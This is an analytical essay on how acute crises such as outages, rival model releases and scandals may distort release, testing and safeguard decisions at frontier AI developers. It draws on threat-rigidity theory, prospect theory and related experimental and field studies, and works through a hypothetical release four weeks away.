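# How acute crisis pressure distorts safety decisions inside AI developers

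## Safety decisions in an AI developer and the crises that press on them

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what current systems can do. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies regularly make safety decisions, which are choices to release, delay, restrict or stop an AI system, or to disclose something about it, based on the harm it might do. Most of these decisions come up during normal business, but some come up when the company is in a crisis because its service has failed, a rival has overtaken it or a scandal has broken. People disagree about how such crises affect the decisions.

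California sets a legal definition for these companies in a statute called SB 53. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the law defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (elementary calculations), including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is a company that trains such models and has annual revenue above $500 million. The law's duties include adopting a written governance framework and reporting safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

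A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before the company develops it further or releases it. Many developers had written one before any law required it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a release, and eight did so for halting development. Developers often revise their frameworks. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its own that August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

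### The decisions and the people who take them

The decision outsiders watch most closely is whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes two kinds of test that come before release. "Scalable evaluations" are automated, and the company decides in advance which scores would indicate that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. "Deep dives" are slower and are used to check what the automated scores mean. They can include laboratory studies, assessments by outside evaluators and red-teaming, in which experts try to draw out harmful behaviour. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and either concludes that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or asks for more research. A model that has crossed one needs adequate safeguards before release.

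Developers also decide whether to stop a test or a training run. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its frontier training while Anthropic saw no need to pause. OpenAI described the background in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing a security incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability.

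A company can add or weaken a safeguard without changing its release date. By September 2026 OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and said in *Path to Astra* that this required stronger safeguards. Safeguards can use a lot of computing power. The "20%" in Constantin's headline is the extra computing power that OpenAI's new monitoring uses. Whenever computing power is short, somebody will propose trimming a safeguard that uses that much.

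A developer must also decide what to tell outsiders and when. The law requires some disclosures but leaves many to the company. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which a model behaves in ways its makers did not intend, along with six reports covering the previous six months.

The people who make these decisions range from engineers on a night shift to directors. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written mainly to meet legal requirements, describes the junior end of that range. Reports of a possible incident may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff judge how serious it is and alert the right teams, who contain the damage and then look for the root cause. In practice, whoever is on call may have to make the first safety decision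 in a crisis, which is whether to switch something off.

Release decisions are made much higher in the company. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision. A Safety and Security Committee led by Zico Kolter does this work for the board and, according to the OpenAI Foundation, governs safety practices across the whole company. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who choose some of the directors. METR found that Microsoft leaves the final decision to executive officers or their delegates, Cohere's chief executive has delegated it to the chief scientist, and the South Korean internet company Naver leaves it to the board. Except at Naver,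 the people with the final say are mostly a few senior executives who also answer for revenue, and how far a safety committee can resist them is a separate question.

### Acute crisis and steady competition

An acute crisis is a sudden event that threatens a company's vital interests and leaves it days or weeks to respond. Steady competition threatens the same interests but has no starting date and sets no deadline. *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (Axios, 2026) described companies relaxing their safeguards in the race to be first, and cited a warning about "race conditions" from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Its main example was Anthropic, which had just narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. Anthropic argued that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace, though it added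 that this situation had not yet arisen. By that account, no particular event forced the revision, so it is an example of steady competition.

The distinction is less clear than this suggests. Axios also noted that the revision came during a dispute with the US government, in which the Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. This was an acute commercial threat, and nobody outside the company can say how much it influenced the revision.

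Acute crises at AI developers come in three main kinds, which differ in what they threaten and how much time they leave.

In an outage, the service stops working or works badly for many users. The company loses revenue and customers' trust every hour, and it has hours or at most a few days to respond. Above all, the engineers want to restore the service, whether or not they know why it failed.

A stronger model from a rival threatens a company's market position, and through that its ability to keep investors and researchers. The company's own product still works as well as it did before. Managers have days or weeks to respond, but they largely set this deadline themselves, since no customer or regulator requires a response by a given date.

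A public scandal threatens the company's reputation and legal position, and sometimes the jobs of the people deciding what to do. Journalists want a statement within hours, but regulators and courts move more slowly, so the decisions that matter for safety may stretch over weeks. One kind of crisis can also turn into another, as when an outage exposes customers' conversations and becomes a scandal the same day.

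### What counts as distortion

Distortion is the difference between the decision people make under pressure and the one they would have made on the same evidence without it. A reckless company that releases badly tested models whether or not it is in a crisis shows no distortion, because the crisis does not make its decisions worse. Distortion can also make decisions too cautious, as when managers withdraw a harmless feature because a newspaper has attacked it.

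Pressure often stops people from collecting evidence, so comparing decisions made on the same evidence can miss its effect. A release can look reasonable on the available results only because somebody cancelled the test that would have counted against it. Cutting a test short therefore has to count as a separate safety decision, to be compared with what the same people would have done about that test outside a crisis.

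A crisis may also reveal information relevant to the safety decision. If a rival has just released a model that helps with the same dangerous tasks, holding back one's own model may now prevent less harm. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk already present from other companies' models. People who change their minds only because the risk has changed have not given way to pressure, but they have given way if the same argument would not have persuaded them without sales at stake.

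A company in a crisis decides once, so nobody can see what it would have decided without the pressure. Comparing it with other companies helps little. OpenAI and Anthropic reached different conclusions about pausing in August 2026, but they had different models and different evidence, so their difference is very weak evidence of how pressure affected either decision. The company's own earlier decisions are a better comparison, but still an imperfect one, because each new model is more capable than the last.

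The public record is also thin. OpenAI undertakes to publish its reasoning for major releases but may redact it. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is ultimately a matter of "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and such a judgement can become more lenient without anyone breaking a rule. Outsiders sometimes cannot even establish who was involved. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

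Comparing a crisis decision with the written rules does not isolate the effect of the crisis, because developers also fall short of their rules in calm periods. In an October 2024 review of the first year under its policy, kept in the framework's version history, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that one round of evaluations had finished three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. If a rival had launched something at the time, an observer might have blamed the launch for these lapses.

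### Three signs

An observer can sometimes detect that a company is making decisions differently than it usually does. The most important changes are that it consults fewer sources, involves fewer people, and accepts weaker evidence.

OpenAI's usual sources of safety evidence range from automated tests to outside evaluators, but much of the slower work is optional. The company promises independent testing of capabilities only where it judges that a release warrants it, and then only "when available and feasible", so it can skip this testing during a crisis without breaking its promise. The only way to notice the omission is to compare the release's testing with what earlier models of similar importance received.

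Counting signatures makes it easy to miss a fall in the number of people involved in a decision. Anthropic's experts draft the company's periodic risk reports, colleagues comment on gaps and weak methods, and both the draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the company hurried the comment stage, the same two people would still sign. The number of other people who had a chance to object before the signing is therefore more informative than the number of signatures.

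The standard of proof is the hardest of the three to observe, and probably the most important. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. The burden of proof then lies with whoever thinks the model is below the threshold. Under pressure, it can shift to the people asking for delay, who then have to prove that the model is dangerous. The same ambiguous test score would lead a company to add safeguards under the first standard and to release the model under the second. This shift is easier when the evidence is already uncertain. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that confident answers were getting harder to reach and rested on more subjective assessments than it would like.

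Speed is not a sign that crisis pressure has distorted a decision. An engineer can decide in ten minutes exactly what the company would have chosen with more time, and sometimes the company has already planned the response. An earlier version of Anthropic's framework, which METR excerpts, committed the company to rehearse its response to several emergencies, including a security incident involving model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In its own framework, xAI reserves the option of shutting a system down completely until it has worked out a more targeted response. An engineer can carry out such a plan without distortion while consulting almost nobody. Slow decisions can also be badly distorted, as when lawyers delay a disclosure for weeks because the company is already in the news.

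### A model due in four weeks

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in four weeks, and this morning a rival released a stronger one. The developer still has two tests for dangerous capabilities to finish. One is an automated test of whether the model can carry out a cyberattack without human help, and it will take another week. In the other, biologists are assessing how much the model would help a novice produce a known pathogen, which will take three more weeks. That leaves one week before the planned release to weigh the results and add safeguards.

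By the afternoon the chief executive is asking whether the launch could happen in ten days. Neither the developer's own model nor the testers' findings have changed since yesterday. The company could keep its original launch date. It could launch in ten days with the cyberattack test complete and the biology study abandoned halfway. Or it could launch then but assume the biology study would have had a bad result, and apply the safeguards that result would require, provided they are ready.

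Abandoning the study is the most obvious decision that crisis pressure may have distorted. To tell whether it did, one would have to know whether the same staff would have skipped the study in a quiet month. They might have, for example, if this model differs little from a predecessor that came through the same study easily. Details of the week would also help. For instance, the biologists may learn of the new date from a company-wide message, or the launch memo may read "no sign of danger so far" where earlier memos read "we have ruled this out".

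Four views of how organisations behave under threat lead to different expectations about this company:

- If threat narrows attention and concentrates control, the chief executive and a few deputies will settle the matter among themselves, using what they already know and doing what the company usually does.
- If threatened organisations take bigger risks, the same executives will gamble on an early launch that they would have refused while they were ahead.
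- If everyday pressure does more harm than crises, the rival's release matters rather little, because months of ordinary haste have already determined how thorough the two tests could be.
- If crises make developers safer, the shock will win senior attention and money for weaknesses that nobody had time for last month, and the company will come out of it with better safeguards than it had planned.

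## The view that threat narrows attention and concentrates control

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed threat-rigidity theory in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981). They argued that people facing a threat take in less information, leave decisions to fewer people and fall back on the response they know best. According to Amabile and Conti's *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing* (1999), Staw and his colleagues defined a threat as an event or circumstance from which people expect harm to their vital interests. A rival's stronger model, an outage or a scandal would qualify.

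Staw and his co-authors reviewed existing studies and offered no new data. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary for practitioners, their evidence on individuals came largely from stress experiments of the 1940s and 1950s. For groups they relied on research into cohesion and conformity, and for organisations on studies of crisis and cutbacks. Researchers in these fields used "threat" and "control" in slightly different senses, and Staw and his co-authors conceded that this made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. So the idea that one process operates in both a frightened person and a large company began as a proposal, which later researchers had to test.

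### From threat to habit

The process starts with stress, which makes an anxious person concentrate on whatever looks most important, miss less prominent details and interpret new information according to what they already expected. Psychologists of the period also held that stress strengthens the response a person has practised most, which they called the dominant response. For example, an engineer on night duty who sees errors climbing might restart the component that failed last time. The log may contain a line pointing to a different cause, but the engineer is much less likely to notice it than they would be without the stress.

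Group behaviour adds to the effect. If members think the threat comes from outside and that they can beat it, they draw together, support their leaders and press one another to agree. They ignore alternatives to the favoured solution, and the dominant members gain influence. This resembles groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's name for the way close-knit groups suppress doubts to stay united. Janis mainly blamed cohesion, but every case behind his theory also involved an external threat, so Staw and his co-authors suggested that the threat might start the process. Psych Safety notes that they cited an experiment in which making a group more cohesive had not worsened its decisions.

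When an organisation is under threat, messages arrive faster than managers can deal with them, so senior people rely on what they already know and on simplified reports. Authority moves up the hierarchy, procedures become more formal, and managers cut costs to conserve resources. Staw and his co-authors called this a "mechanistic shift".

These changes can reinforce one another. A chief executive who consults fewer people hears fewer objections, so the familiar plan looks better supported than it is. Staff who see that senior executives have taken over the decision have less reason to send them information. This account can plausibly explain bad decisions by people who sincerely believe in their company's safety rules, because it doesn't require anyone to care less about safety or want to take a bigger risk.

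Staw and his co-authors also predicted that cohesion would fall, leaders would lose control and dissent would appear if members blamed the threat on their own group's failings or did not expect to win. On this reasoning, a developer should become more united when a rival releases a better model, but might split after causing a scandal through its own negligence.

### When habit helps

Staw and his co-authors argued that rigidity does harm when circumstances have changed so much that past experience no longer applies. When a threat is familiar, or circumstances have changed only a little, the response that worked last time may well be the best one available. Plotnick and Turoff (2014), in *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, reviewed the later research for emergency managers and similarly concluded that learned responses sometimes work, but are often harmful when the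 threat is large, unforeseen and new.

An engineer who reverses the latest software update during an outage may be doing what a longer investigation would recommend. Most outages have ordinary causes, and engineers have this habit because it usually works.

A rival's release is harder to classify as a familiar or a new threat. The leading developers have overtaken one another many times and know how to respond commercially. But the model a company wants to launch in reply may be more capable than any it has launched before, so whether it could help a novice make a pathogen may be a new question. A fast launch could therefore make commercial sense but be a bad safety decision. Managers would see the commercial result within weeks but might never find out how close they had come to causing serious harm, so they would have little reason to doubt the habit of launching quickly.

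### Experiments on groups and individuals

Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly tested the theory on groups in *Group Decision Making Under Threat* (1985), using a business simulation called the Tycoon Game. Groups under threat restricted their information processing, as the theory predicts, but did not show the predicted concentration of control.

Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, looked at control more closely. They recruited 78 male students at a US Navy technical school and told each one that he would work with a partner shown on a television screen, who was in fact a recording. The partner was either "Lieutenant Webster", who outranked the student, or "Seaman Webster", whom the student outranked. The researchers also told some of the students that a small amount of tear gas would enter the room during the task, though none did, and that only their own final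 score would count for the team.

On each of 25 slides, students chose which of two chequered patterns had more white. Each student made a first choice, saw his partner's choice and then made a final one. The amounts of white were so close that neither answer was clearly right, and the researchers arranged for the partner to disagree most of the time. They measured how often each student kept his own answer after a disagreement.

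Without the threat, students who outranked their partner kept their own answer 73% of the time, and students who were outranked did so 57% of the time. Under threat, the figures fell to 60% and 41%. Juniors deferred more, as the theory predicts, but so did seniors, who should have listened less according to the theory. Driskell and Salas found no sign that stress affected the two ranks differently.

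This is good evidence against a simple version of the theory, in which stress makes every leader autocratic, but weaker evidence about companies. Each student had only one other person to consult. The tear gas had nothing to do with the task, whereas a company that handles a crisis well can remove the threat. Because the slides had no right answer, the experiment could not show whether listening more led to better decisions. Driskell and Salas suggested that leaders of large organisations might still centralise and rely on a few trusted subordinates, even if leaders of small groups listen to everyone. A chief executive could listen unusually closely to the six people in the room while several hundred others had no way to be heard.

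Earlier experiments had also produced conflicting results. In a 1958 experiment that Driskell and Salas review, groups accepted more of their leader's suggestions during periods of stress. In a 1955 experiment, stressed groups of four asked for opinions more often and competed less for leadership.

Other researchers measured how well groups decided. Marlene Turner, with Pratkanis, Probasco and Leve, gave groups labels to make them feel more cohesive and threatened their members' self-esteem. Groups given both treatments made poor decisions. In a later experiment in the series, groups in the same position decided better when the researchers gave them an excuse for possible failure in advance. The excuse added no information about the problem, so the groups had probably been protecting their image, which weakens the case for narrowed attention as the cause. *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and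 Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* describes a simulated conflict over values and scarce resources, in which groups that felt a large increase in threat solved problems less well, whether their cohesion was rising or stable. Poor performance in these studies does not show that the groups had fallen back on habit, because a group can decide badly in other ways.

The most direct challenge to the claim that threat makes people fall back on habit comes from experiments on individuals. In a thesis on decision-making under threat, Laycock found that threatened participants scored lower and took longer to improve, but were also less likely to stick with a choice and more responsive to short-term rewards. In a later task, where the best option could change, threat made people revise their beliefs more after each result and choose more consistently whatever they currently believed was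 best. They performed badly because they overreacted to the latest results, which is nearly the opposite of rigidity. Executives who behaved this way might still rush out a launch after a rival's release, but they would be overreacting to the news rather than falling back on habit.

The laboratory evidence that threat damages decisions is fairly good. The evidence that it restricts information is reasonable, and the evidence that it concentrates control in small groups is weak. Whether threat makes people repeat what they know seems to depend on the task.

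### Field studies of firms

The theory's claims about control may hold only in larger organisations, so field studies matter more here. The largest, *Tightening the leash after a threat* (Stoker, Garretsen and Soudis, 2019), used an existing database to compare employees' ratings of their managers from before and after the start of the 2008 financial crisis. The data covered more than 20,000 managers in 980 organisations across 36 countries.

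Directive leadership rose significantly. In this style, the manager makes the decisions, gives detailed instructions and expects people to follow them. The University of Groningen's *Leaders did react but didn't change* describes managers becoming stricter and allowing less autonomy. The increase was larger in manufacturing and in countries where people more readily accept hierarchy. Stoker and colleagues had expected the difference between countries because managers in more hierarchical ones already usually lead by giving orders. This is some of the better evidence that threatened managers fall back on what they know.

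The crisis reached almost everyone, so the study has no comparison group, and other changes around 2008 could account for part of the increase. The study also measured how managers treated their staff, and a manager can give stricter orders without making worse decisions. Stoker and colleagues cite research by Philippe Aghion and others that appears to conflict with theirs, because it found that firms that suffered more in the same crisis decentralised more. Both findings could hold if firms let lower-level managers decide more while those managers became stricter with their own teams, but nobody has shown that this happened.

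Amabile and Conti's study is smaller but closer to the case of an AI developer, because it followed a single company, an electronics manufacturer with more than 30,000 employees. In 1993, after disappointing profits and a radical shift in the company's main market, its chairman announced that it would cut 12–15% of its workforce. The researchers happened to have surveyed 455 employees a few months earlier. They then surveyed new random samples of 102 people during the cuts, 87 as the cuts ended and 110 about five months later.

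The average rating for creativity fell from 2.73 before the cuts to 2.35 in the middle of them, and in the last survey it was still significantly below its starting level. Productivity also fell, but by the last survey it was no longer significantly lower. Employees reported less support for new ideas and more obstacles to them during the cuts, and both improved somewhat afterwards. This roughly fits the idea that threatened people can keep up familiar work but struggle with anything new. At an AI developer, routine testing might recover from a crisis well before anyone designed a test for a new danger.

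That comparison is limited because the respondents had all kept their jobs, no later survey had a response rate above 37%, and the ratings were employees' own impressions. The cuts also lasted more than a year, much longer than the days or weeks of an acute crisis, and short and long threats may well have different effects. *Decreasing Organizational Size*, a theoretical paper, proposes that job cuts make structures more mechanistic in the short term and that the threat then wanes. If so, a company in its first week of crisis should be more rigid than the electronics firm was after a year.

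In *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, Furr and Snow studied every firm in the carburettor industry over twenty years in which a newer technology, electronic fuel injection, was replacing the carburettor. The threatened firms became more innovative for a while, which Furr and Snow call a last gasp. They see this as evidence that firms respond to threats actively and rationally. The finding counts against the idea that threatened firms stop innovating, but less clearly against the idea that they rely on habit, because a carburettor firm that responds by building a better carburettor is doing more of what it does best.

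Management sometimes becomes rigid before a crisis. In *Managerial autism*, Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues studied five young Australian firms that grew quickly around the time of the financial crisis, and concluded that rigid management was partly a cause of trouble as well as a result. The sample is too small to establish much, but AI developers are also young and fast-growing, and one whose managers make narrow decisions during a crisis may have been run that way for months.

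### What counts as a threat

DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than four decades of this research in *Old Habits Die Hard*, published in the *Journal of Management*. They found that the theory is popular, but that researchers who use it have often strayed from its assumptions and core arguments and have developed it little. They call for more work on which threats produce rigid responses, under what conditions, and how the effects develop over time and across levels, which are basic questions for a theory this old. The theory's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it is right, since many of the papers that cite it do not test what Staw and his co-authors proposed.

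Vagueness about what counts as a threat is a practical problem. Layoffs, a worldwide recession, an insult to one's self-esteem and the prospect of tear gas have all served as threats in the studies above, and there is no strong reason to expect the same response to each.

*Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* (Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber, 2001) proposes a distinction between the kind of threat that matters in threat-rigidity theory and the kind that matters in prospect theory, which describes how people choose between risky options when they expect to lose. According to Stoker and colleagues, the first kind reduces an organisation's control over its situation, and managers respond with internal changes, such as tighter supervision, while the second makes a loss of resources likely, and managers respond with actions directed at the outside world.

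If this is right, threat-rigidity theory should explain some AI crises better than others. An outage with an unknown cause takes away control, and a sudden government demand may do the same. A rival's release mainly threatens a loss of customers, and launching a product in response is directed outside the company. But a rival's release can also leave executives with no idea where the market will be in a month, which looks more like a loss of control. Most crises probably involve both kinds of threat, so the distinction will rarely be enough to predict how a developer will respond.

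### A developer's best-learned response

In threat-rigidity theory, a threatened company falls back on whatever it has practised most, which does not have to mean freezing. For an AI developer, the most practised activity is probably shipping products. The leading developers release models and updates many times a year, and their staff know how to prepare, schedule and announce a launch. They have far less practice at withholding a finished model. Most published safety frameworks set conditions for halting a release, but a company can have such a condition for years without ever using it. The theory therefore gives reason to expect that most developers would launch faster under threat.

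Infrastructure engineers are used to restoring service, lawyers to limiting what the company discloses, and safety researchers to running their standard tests. If control over the decision is concentrated in the chief executive and a few deputies, the company will tend to follow their habits instead, and they have usually spent more time on products and investors than on testing.

Automated safety tests should survive a crisis relatively well, because they are also habits, repeated on model after model, and take little effort to keep up. A laboratory study with outside biologists is much more likely to be cut, because somebody has to arrange it, pay for it and interpret the results. Expensive safeguards are also at risk, since threatened managers try to save resources. But Staw and his co-authors expected threatened organisations to become more formal, so managers might follow written safety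 requirements more strictly than usual while dropping everything the rules leave optional.

A company can change its best-learned response by practising a different one. If its staff have repeatedly rehearsed stopping a release and its executives have stopped one, they may stop the next one more readily under threat. OpenAI's partial pause in training in August 2026 gave its managers some experience of this kind, though one pause is little practice compared with years of launches.

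The theory can become impossible to refute, because whether a company launches early or delays, one can say afterward that it was following its habit. The only protection is to identify that habit before the crisis, using the company's record of how often it has moved launches forward or back and what it did the last time a test was unfinished on the planned date.

### What to expect in the four-week case

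The theory makes fairly specific predictions about the example developer, whose rival has just released a stronger model. The chief executive will settle the launch date with a few deputies, probably within a day or two. They will rely on results they already have, including those from the previous model. They will let the automated cyberattack test finish, because the company always runs it and it will be done within the ten days. They will abandon the biology study, or treat its first half as if it were the whole study. Colleagues who would normally comment on the safety report will get less time, or will see it only after the date is fixed.

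The remaining option was to launch in ten days but apply the safeguards that a bad biology result would require. Whether the executives choose it probably depends on whether they have done so before. A company that routinely assumes the worst when a test is inconclusive could still take this familiar step under pressure. At a company that has never done it, somebody would have to think of it, persuade the chief executive and get the safeguards ready within days, which threatened organisations are probably particularly bad at doing.

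An early launch would be weak evidence for the theory, because executives who had knowingly decided to gamble would launch early too. How they decided would be more informative. Gamblers might consult widely, hear that the biology study could turn out badly and go ahead anyway. Under threat rigidity, the executives would hardly discuss the study. Minutes and messages from that week could show which happened, if anyone outside the company ever saw them.

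The theory would be weakened if the chief executive responded to the rival's release by consulting more people than usual, such as by asking the biologists for their interim findings, bringing in an outside evaluator, or inviting objections from staff who normally have no part in launches. It would also be weakened if a company with a long record of launching on schedule did something new, such as releasing the model only to a small group of vetted customers while the study continued. A single such case could be an exception. But if several developers consulted more widely after a rival's release than they did for their own launches in quiet months, the central claim about information and control would be wrong for this kind of crisis.

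## The view that threatened organisations take bigger risks

An early launch can be a deliberate gamble to regain a lost position rather than a habit, and prospect theory suggests why executives might take it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the theory in 1979 to explain how people choose between options with uncertain results. They argued that people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, often their current position, and that people facing a loss will take risks they would otherwise refuse. If organisations behave the same way, a developer should gamble more after a rival overtakes it than it did while it was ahead.

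### Why a loss makes a gamble attractive

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the theory's value function, which converts a gain or loss into how good or bad it seems to the person choosing. The function has two important features. One is diminishing sensitivity, which means that the first 10 points of a loss hurt more than the next 10. The other is loss aversion, which means that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. For a change of size x, their estimates give:

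- value of a gain = x^0.88
- value of a loss = −2.25 × x^0.88

The exponent and the loss factor are medians from 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and sure amounts of money on a computer.

Suppose the executives of an overtaken developer expect to lose 10 points of market share if they keep to their schedule. If they launch early, they have an even chance of losing 20 points or nothing. The expected loss is 10 points either way. The certain loss has a value of −2.25 × 10^0.88, or about −17.1. A loss of 20 points has a value of about −31.4, and a 50% chance of it halves that to −15.7. The gamble therefore seems less bad to the executives, so they launch early.

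This calculation takes the probabilities at face value. In the full theory, people underweight moderate and high probabilities, which makes the gamble even more attractive. Tversky and Kahneman calculated that a certain loss of $100 seems as bad as a 64% chance of losing $200. By the same ratio, the executives would accept an expected loss of almost 13 points to avoid a certain loss of 10.

Loss aversion does not affect this preference, because both options are losses and the factor of 2.25 applies equally to each. It matters once the gamble can bring a gain. Suppose the executives had already accepted the loss of 10 points and judged everything from their new position. The early launch would then offer an even chance of gaining or losing 10 points. Its value to them would be about −4.7, compared with zero for staying where they are, so they would refuse the gamble they took before.

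The prediction therefore depends on whether executives still compare their position with last week's, and Tversky and Kahneman had no formal theory of how people choose their reference point. If people get used to losses over time, they should be most tempted to gamble soon after the shock. This would make acute crises dangerous in a way that slow declines are not.

The theory predicts more caution about unlikely disasters, because people usually give small probabilities too much weight. Executives might therefore be more cautious about a slight chance that a model will help somebody make a pathogen than about losing market share. But Tversky and Kahneman observed that people sometimes ignore very small probabilities. And most of the harm from a pathogen would fall on people outside the company, so executives who are thinking about market share may not count it as their own loss.

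The evidence that people gamble to avoid losses is weaker than the theory's fame suggests. In the 1992 experiment, participants took the gamble in 87% of choices about likely losses. But *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* repeated one of Tversky and Kahneman's earlier problems and found that 84% of people avoided risk when choosing between gains and 56% still did so when choosing between losses. In *Divergence and Convergence of Risky Decision Making Across Prospective Gains and Losses*, participants facing losses were on average neutral towards risk by one measure and only weakly attracted to it by another. People seem to become less cautious when they face a loss, but many still don't gamble.

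### Targets and survival

Researchers who study companies usually replace the reference point with an aspiration level, the performance that managers regard as satisfactory. The idea comes from Richard Cyert and James March's behavioural theory of the firm. Managers base the level on their own past results or those of similar firms. When performance falls below it, they look for remedies and accept more risk. A developer that expects to have the best model can fall below its aspiration level as soon as a rival releases a better one.

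*Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) concluded that managers give little attention to estimates of probability and a lot to critical performance targets. It also found that managers distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling. These findings make it doubtful that executives weigh options as precisely as the market-share example implies. A chief executive may simply see that the company has missed its target and look for whatever could close the gap.

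March and Shapira later proposed that managers' attention moves between the aspiration level and a survival point, where performance is so poor that the organisation fails. After a bad result, managers who are thinking about the aspiration level see a gap they can close and take risks to close it, while those who are thinking about survival see a step towards failure and become cautious.

An experiment with managers supports the idea of a survival point. In *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980) offered managers a choice between a certain loss and an even chance of losing twice as much or nothing, then varied the odds to measure each manager's attitude to risk. Of the 224 managers who gave usable answers, 71% favoured risk. The researchers also told a group of senior managers that a $20 million loss would cause severe cash problems and possibly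 bankruptcy. When they added this ruinous loss to the choices of 75 managers, 64% switched to avoiding risk. The losses were imaginary, so the managers had no reason to panic, but the study shows that experienced managers can favour a gamble over a certain loss and still refuse one that could destroy the company.

Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, looked for the same pattern in real decisions. They followed 11 listed Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995, a total of 178 yearly observations. The firms ranged from fewer than 600 employees to more than 78,000. They treated expanding a factory as the risky decision, because demand for ships fluctuates and a firm cannot easily get rid of specialised machinery it turns out not to need.

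Small shipbuilders cut back on expansion when their results fell below their own recent record. Large ones expanded more or did not react, depending on the measure of performance. Audia and Greve argue that a large firm can survive several bad years, so its managers concentrate on getting back to that record, while managers of a small firm worry about survival. They controlled for differences in cash flow, which makes it less likely that the small firms cut back because they could not pay for new machinery.

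Two other findings count against applying this directly to AI. The shipbuilders responded to their own past results but not to the average performance of their rivals, whereas a rival's release hurts an AI developer mainly by comparison. Audia and Greve suggest that the managers considered their firms too different from one another to compare, and note that Greve had found that comparison strongly affected radio stations, which are much more alike. AI developers are probably closer to the radio stations, because customers can run competing models on the same task. Audia and Greve also cite Greve's earlier research on shipbuilders, which found that poor performance led firms to spend more on research but did not affect whether they launched innovations. Poor results may therefore lead a company to do more research without making it launch sooner.

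An AI developer's survival point is hard to locate. Google can probably absorb a bad year at Google DeepMind. An independent developer that relies on investors may be closer to failure than its size suggests, because investors could withdraw after one disappointing model. Even if its executives focus on survival, they may not delay a launch. A cautious shipbuilder can leave its factory as it is, but executives at an AI developer may think that waiting would ruin the company. They could then see an early launch as the cautious choice for the company, even though it increased the danger to everyone else.

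### An experimental AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when a rival is ahead. They recruited 338 people online and paired them as competing companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more right away. After five rounds, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize. But the more often players had chosen Unsafe, the more likely the winner was to suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

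The researchers had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players with more appetite for risk would choose it more often. The results supported neither prediction. In unplanned analyses, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, though this result was statistically fragile.

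Players who were behind had good reason to take risks because, under the rules, the setback could affect only someone who won or tied. A player who was going to lose anyway gave up nothing by choosing Unsafe, so prospect theory's assumption that people feel losses especially keenly is not needed to explain that choice. A real developer that loses the race, however, might still have to answer for harm its model caused. The stronger finding, that players copied an opponent's unsafe choice, may be more useful. If it holds for companies, a rival that visibly skips tests could lower a developer's standards more than one that releases a better model after careful testing.

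### Threats to resources and threats to control

Threat-rigidity theory and prospect theory can both be right if threat-rigidity theory applies to threats to control and prospect theory applies to threats to resources. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* drew that distinction and found that threats had the effects the two theories predict, but opportunities did not.

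George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006) developed the distinction further in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*. They proposed that managers who expect to lose resources try something unconventional, while managers who expect to lose control copy what respected organisations already do. For example, when the state cut its funding, the University of Wisconsin broke with normal budgeting practice and used written narratives to argue for money. Pharmacists whose professional autonomy was challenged kept to behaviour their profession approved of. George and colleagues took both cases from earlier research to illustrate their argument, not to test it.

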